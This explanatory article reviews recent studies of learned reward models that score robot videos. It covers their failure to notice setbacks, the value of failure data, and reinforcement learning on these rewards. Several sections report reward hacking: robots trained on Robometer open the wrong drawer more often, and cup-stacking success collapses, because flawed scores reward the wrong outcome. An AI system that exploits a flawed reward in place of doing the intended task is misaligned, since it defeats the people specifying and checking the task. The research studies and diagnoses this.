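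The individual videos suggest a better explanation. The researchers told their own two-armed robot to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores, since the hands had reached the lid, lifted it and brought it to the table. In a RoboArena video of a robot pouring nuts onto a plate, GVL and ReWiND also kept raising their scores while nuts spilled over the edge. The lid example is stronger evidence because the instruction included the condition, and a model that doesn't mark a robot down for breaking a stated condition is unlikely to do so for an unstated one.

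### Tests with stronger models

For GVL, Tian and colleagues used GPT-5, released in August 2025. Liang and colleagues ran a later test with 27 evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, and annotators marked frame by frame which parts of each task were complete. The reference score falls when the robot undoes part of the task, for example by dropping an object it had already placed.

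The researchers tested the general-purpose models in two ways, showing them either two frames at a time or the whole sequence in order. The table gives results for detecting when progress fell.

| Model | Share of reported falls that were real | Share of real falls that it reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 73.6% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 69.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames | 32.6% | 35.5% |
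| Robometer (4B) | 18.1% | 26.3% |
| GVL, using Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 42.2% |
| Robo-Dopamine (3B) | 13.5% | 40.1% |
| RoboReward (4B) | 20.9% | 4.4% |

The strongest models raise fewer false alarms when given the whole sequence, but they still miss about three quarters of the setbacks. RoboReward's five grades are too coarse to register most changes. In one video, a robot putting books back knocks the shelf over. Of the nine models whose scores the researchers plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, but two gave a higher score at the end than before the fall.

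Models did much better at judging how an attempt ended. In tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol's final score identified the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. Even for RoboReward, the tenth of attempts it scored highest contained about twice the usual share of full successes. These models can therefore help people sort recordings, even if their moment-by-moment scores would make a poor reward.

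The general-purpose models' mistakes also follow a pattern. The models often reported a loss of progress when a robot dropped an object, which looks like a setback. When a robot put an object neatly in the wrong place, they reported a loss of progress barely more often than at any other moment, because recognising the mistake requires checking the instruction. None of the models could report that the camera did not show the relevant part of the scene, and in those cases most of the models that compared two frames reported progress.

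Annotators in this study recorded what the robot had completed, not which attempt they preferred, so the study cannot show whether GPT-6.1 Sol would agree with the RoboArena evaluators more often than GPT-5 did. *RoboJudge* (2026) provides a little evidence from a related problem. It reports that even the strongest current models still agree poorly with people about whether the physics is right in computer-generated robot videos and whether the robot follows its instruction.

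### Showing the models what failure looks like

Tian and colleagues blame the models' optimism on their training data. Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, because failed attempts take up robot time, can damage equipment and are no use to a policy that learns by imitation. Researchers often delete the failures they do record. Reversed videos of successes are a poor replacement. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that such videos can show physically implausible events and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, a reversed video of someone picking up a cup shows a hand lowering it carefully to the table, not dropping it.

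Tian and colleagues tested whether examples of failure would help GVL by adding them to its prompt in three forms. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Descriptions with images of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, but did not help with tool use. The third form, which also included a score for each moment of a failed attempt, raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use.

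The researchers generated those moment-by-moment scores with GVL rather than writing them by hand. They ran it ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse attempt as the example. The examples came from the same tasks the model then judged. The gains therefore show that a model can use information about how people expect a particular task to go wrong, but an operator with a new task may not have that information.

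Tian and colleagues also answer several objections to collecting more examples of failure, including that vision-language models have already been trained on many accidents from the internet. They reply that few of those examples involve robots or come with a person's judgement of what was wrong. Newer results support them, since models trained on even more data still miss most setbacks.

Another objection is that cameras miss some things that matter, such as force and touch. Tian and colleagues respond that people can judge these attempts without feeling the forces. That is fair for a lid hitting a bowl, but the models still depend on what the cameras show. In tests by Liang and colleagues, hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every model worse, and extra cameras helped most of the models that could use them.

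Some researchers would prefer models that estimate their own uncertainty. This approach requires examples of failure as well as success, because a designer with only successful examples cannot measure how often a model approves of failures. Others would replace learned rewards with formal rules that a computer can check. Tian and colleagues consider such rules useful but hard to extend to everything that can happen in an open environment. People also have to write the rules, and they can still forget to state some conditions.

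Wang and colleagues built a dataset of 3,156 recordings of real robots handling parcels or scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked 418 intervals in which the robot made a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object. During a mistake, the target score falls as fast as it had been rising, but never below zero, so a two-second mistake cancels two seconds of progress. This gives the model real setbacks to learn from, but the penalty depends on how long the mistake lasts. Dropping a bottle and briefly missing it would lower the score by the same amount if they took equally long, even if the operator considered a broken bottle much worse.

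### Which failures are worth collecting

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failures by training Robometer further on each. The five tasks included taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

| Source | How the researchers obtained the examples | Examples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Guided failures | An operator moved the arm through a mistake by hand, and the robot then repeated the motion | 4 failures, 1 success |
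| Robot attempts | A general-purpose policy tried the task | 20 attempts |
| Human video | A person did the task by hand, mostly making deliberate mistakes | 19 failures, 1 success |
| Simulation | Software added mistakes to a successful run in a copy of the scene | 29 failures, 1 success |

Guided failures take the most effort because each needs an operator and two uses of the robot. Simulated failures take almost no effort once somebody has built the scene, and the simulator labels them automatically. People labelled the other examples on a scale from 0 (no real progress) to 1 (a completed task), in steps of 0.2.

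The researchers then tested the adapted models on 250 attempts by two other robot policies. Five examples per task improved Robometer, whatever their source. Guided failures helped most, and human videos improved its ranking of attempts more than the robot's own failures did, even though the videos showed hands instead of a gripper. Ten robot attempts per task helped about as much as five guided examples, but twenty left the model worse than it was before the extra training. The model also trained longer on larger datasets, so the extra examples may not have been the cause.

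The same examples barely changed GVL's judgements, whereas Tian and colleagues found gains. Several differences between the studies could explain this, including that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, and gave it one score per example instead of a score for every moment. Putting failures in a prompt may help some models, but it doesn't yet work reliably.

### What happens when a robot maximises the score

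Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also used the reward models to train a real robot arm on three of the tasks. They started with π₀, a general-purpose policy trained by imitation, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust its behaviour. They tested each resulting policy in 20 trials per task.

The robot succeeded in 40% of trials on average with the unadapted Robometer as the reward, and in 60% to 73% with the four adapted versions. The version adapted with guided failures had the highest average, but the differences between data sources are too small to rank them with confidence. Over the three tasks, 60% and 73% are 36 and 44 successes in 60 trials. The paper also lists only one random seed for the robot's training, so retraining could change the order.

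The cup-stacking result is less likely to be due to chance. Before any reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 45% of trials. After training on the unadapted reward, it succeeded in 5%, or one trial in 20. Some cups in the scene were already stacked, and Robometer rated the task as about half complete before the robot had moved anything. In a failed pouring attempt, Robometer's score rose to 0.77 because the cup moved in the right way, while a person gave the attempt 0.4.

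Robometer supplied only part of the reward in these experiments. A person also reported whether each attempt had succeeded, and the robot lost a point at every step except the one that completed the task. The improvements therefore don't show that a robot could learn these tasks from a reward model alone. The failure at stacking cups is also more worrying, because the robot got worse even though a person was correctly reporting every success.

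Designers hope to catch a bad reward by testing it on recorded attempts before using it on a robot. Across 15 combinations of reward and task, the robot's success had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's ability to rank recorded attempts and 0.24 with its ability to recognise success. Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues had used the same recordings to choose the best version of each adapted model, so most of the combinations had fairly good scores, which may have weakened the correlations. The recordings exposed the worst combination, Robometer on cup stacking, which scored badly in both tests, but they were little help in choosing between rewards that were already reasonable.

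### Success and failure rising together

A robot's success rate can also be misleading. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in *CriticHack*, using a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot sometimes pulled the upper drawer instead, which the researchers counted as a wrong-object failure. They trained the robot on different rewards and measured the change in percentage points.

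| Reward used in training | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer, a reward model that many researchers use, showed reward misidentification that was hard to see in its average accuracy. Given one success and one failure from the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The average stayed high because wrong-object failures made up only about 17% of all failures, and the others were easy to recognise. Judged by success rate alone, both reward models would also appear to be working.

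Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large departures from the robot's original behaviour. The ideal result is

P_new(ξ) ∝ P_old(ξ)·exp(r(ξ)/κ)

where P_old and P_new are the probabilities of a trajectory ξ before and after training, r is its score, and a larger κ keeps the robot closer to its old behaviour. Under gentle training, any type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts.

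Before training, 17% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14% opened the wrong drawer, with an average of 0.61. The remaining 69% achieved little, and their average works out at about 0.18. If every attempt had exactly the average score for its type and κ were 0.5, training would raise successes to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts to 23%. Both would replace attempts that achieved little. Wrong-drawer attempts would become more common because they score higher than attempts that achieve little, even though they score slightly lower than successes.

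The effect carried over to a real arm. In 120 trials for each reward, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8% of the time before training, 24% after simulated training with Robometer as the reward, and 10% after simulated training with the simulator's record as the reward. In a block-stacking task, Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would lead to more wrong-object stacks. These rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

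A designer can make the same prediction by running the untrained robot, labelling its failures and comparing their average scores. The method was right in all nine studies that Luo and colleagues ran, and they made seven of the predictions before training. But it covers only the types of failure that somebody has thought to label.

They also propose a fix for robots that train in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, redraws the scene and scores the new images. A robot that has opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 11% of trials and succeeded about as often as those trained on the ordinary Robometer score. But the same step would hide side effects. If the robot knocked over a laptop that the instruction didn't mention,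 the simulator would put it back before the reward model scored the scene.

### Using a score to ask for help

A robot can also use a reward model without trying to maximise its score. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) use Robometer to decide when a robot should hand control to a person. The robot asks for help if its estimated progress drops sharply over the last 75 steps or shows no upward trend over the last 225. The person then finishes the task, and the robot learns by imitating the person's corrections. Errors in the reward model can cause unnecessary or missed requests for help, but the robot has no incentive to exploit them.

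On four simulated tasks, this rule distinguished failed attempts from successful ones with a balanced accuracy of at least 96%, meaning the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes. The researchers then used the same settings on a real arm, with 20 trials per test:

| Task | Success before corrections | Success after two rounds of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 65% | 80% |
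| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% |
| Move bread from a toaster to a bowl | 35% | 45% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% |

Two rival methods for deciding when to ask did worse on most of these tasks, although one reached 50% with the bread. With only 20 trials, a difference of one or two successes means little. The rule reacts only after something has gone wrong, and Li and colleagues note that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before it asks. A more basic limit is that the rule is triggered only when progress stops or reverses, so a robot that steadily opens the wrong drawer, or carries coffee smoothly over a laptop, may never trigger it.

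### Rewriting a reward after watching the result

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses video to improve a reward function that a language model writes as code from a description such as "walk forward with a trot gait". The robot trains on this reward in simulation, and a video model describes how the resulting movement differs from the request. The language model then revises the code, using a record of all earlier versions and their results. The method suits qualities such as posture and rhythm, which people can recognise more easily than define.

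Both the record of earlier attempts and the video descriptions seem to help. On three walking tasks, a panel of video models rated the full method 3.98 out of 5 on average. The average was 2.80 without the record and 1.84 without either the record or the descriptions.

People were less impressed when they watched pairs of videos, one from *ROOT* and one from a rival method, and chose the one that better matched the description. They preferred *ROOT* in 51% to 63% of the comparisons that were not ties, depending on the task. Sadikoglu and colleagues do not say how many people took part.

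The video models also gave high scores to some movements that did poorly on other measurements. They gave one rival method 3.94 out of 5 for trotting, although it scored 0% on a measure that combined staying upright, keeping to the right speed, coordinating the legs and moving smoothly. For pacing, in which the legs on each side move together, the same method got 4.17 from the video models and 7% on the corresponding measure. The panel had received, along with the videos, simulator data on whether the robot fell.
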